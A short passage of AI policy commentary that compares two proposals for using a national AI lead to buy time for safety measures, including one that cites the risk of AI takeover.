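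A lead can also be valuable because it gives a country time to be cautious. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend the American lead, partly to gain time to manage the risks of automated research and partly for leverage in negotiations with other countries. Larsen and Dean want to use the year gained from their cap to put a more durable policy in place, because they think a year's delay probably won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. In both proposals, a lead improves safety only if the leading country is willing to give up some of it.
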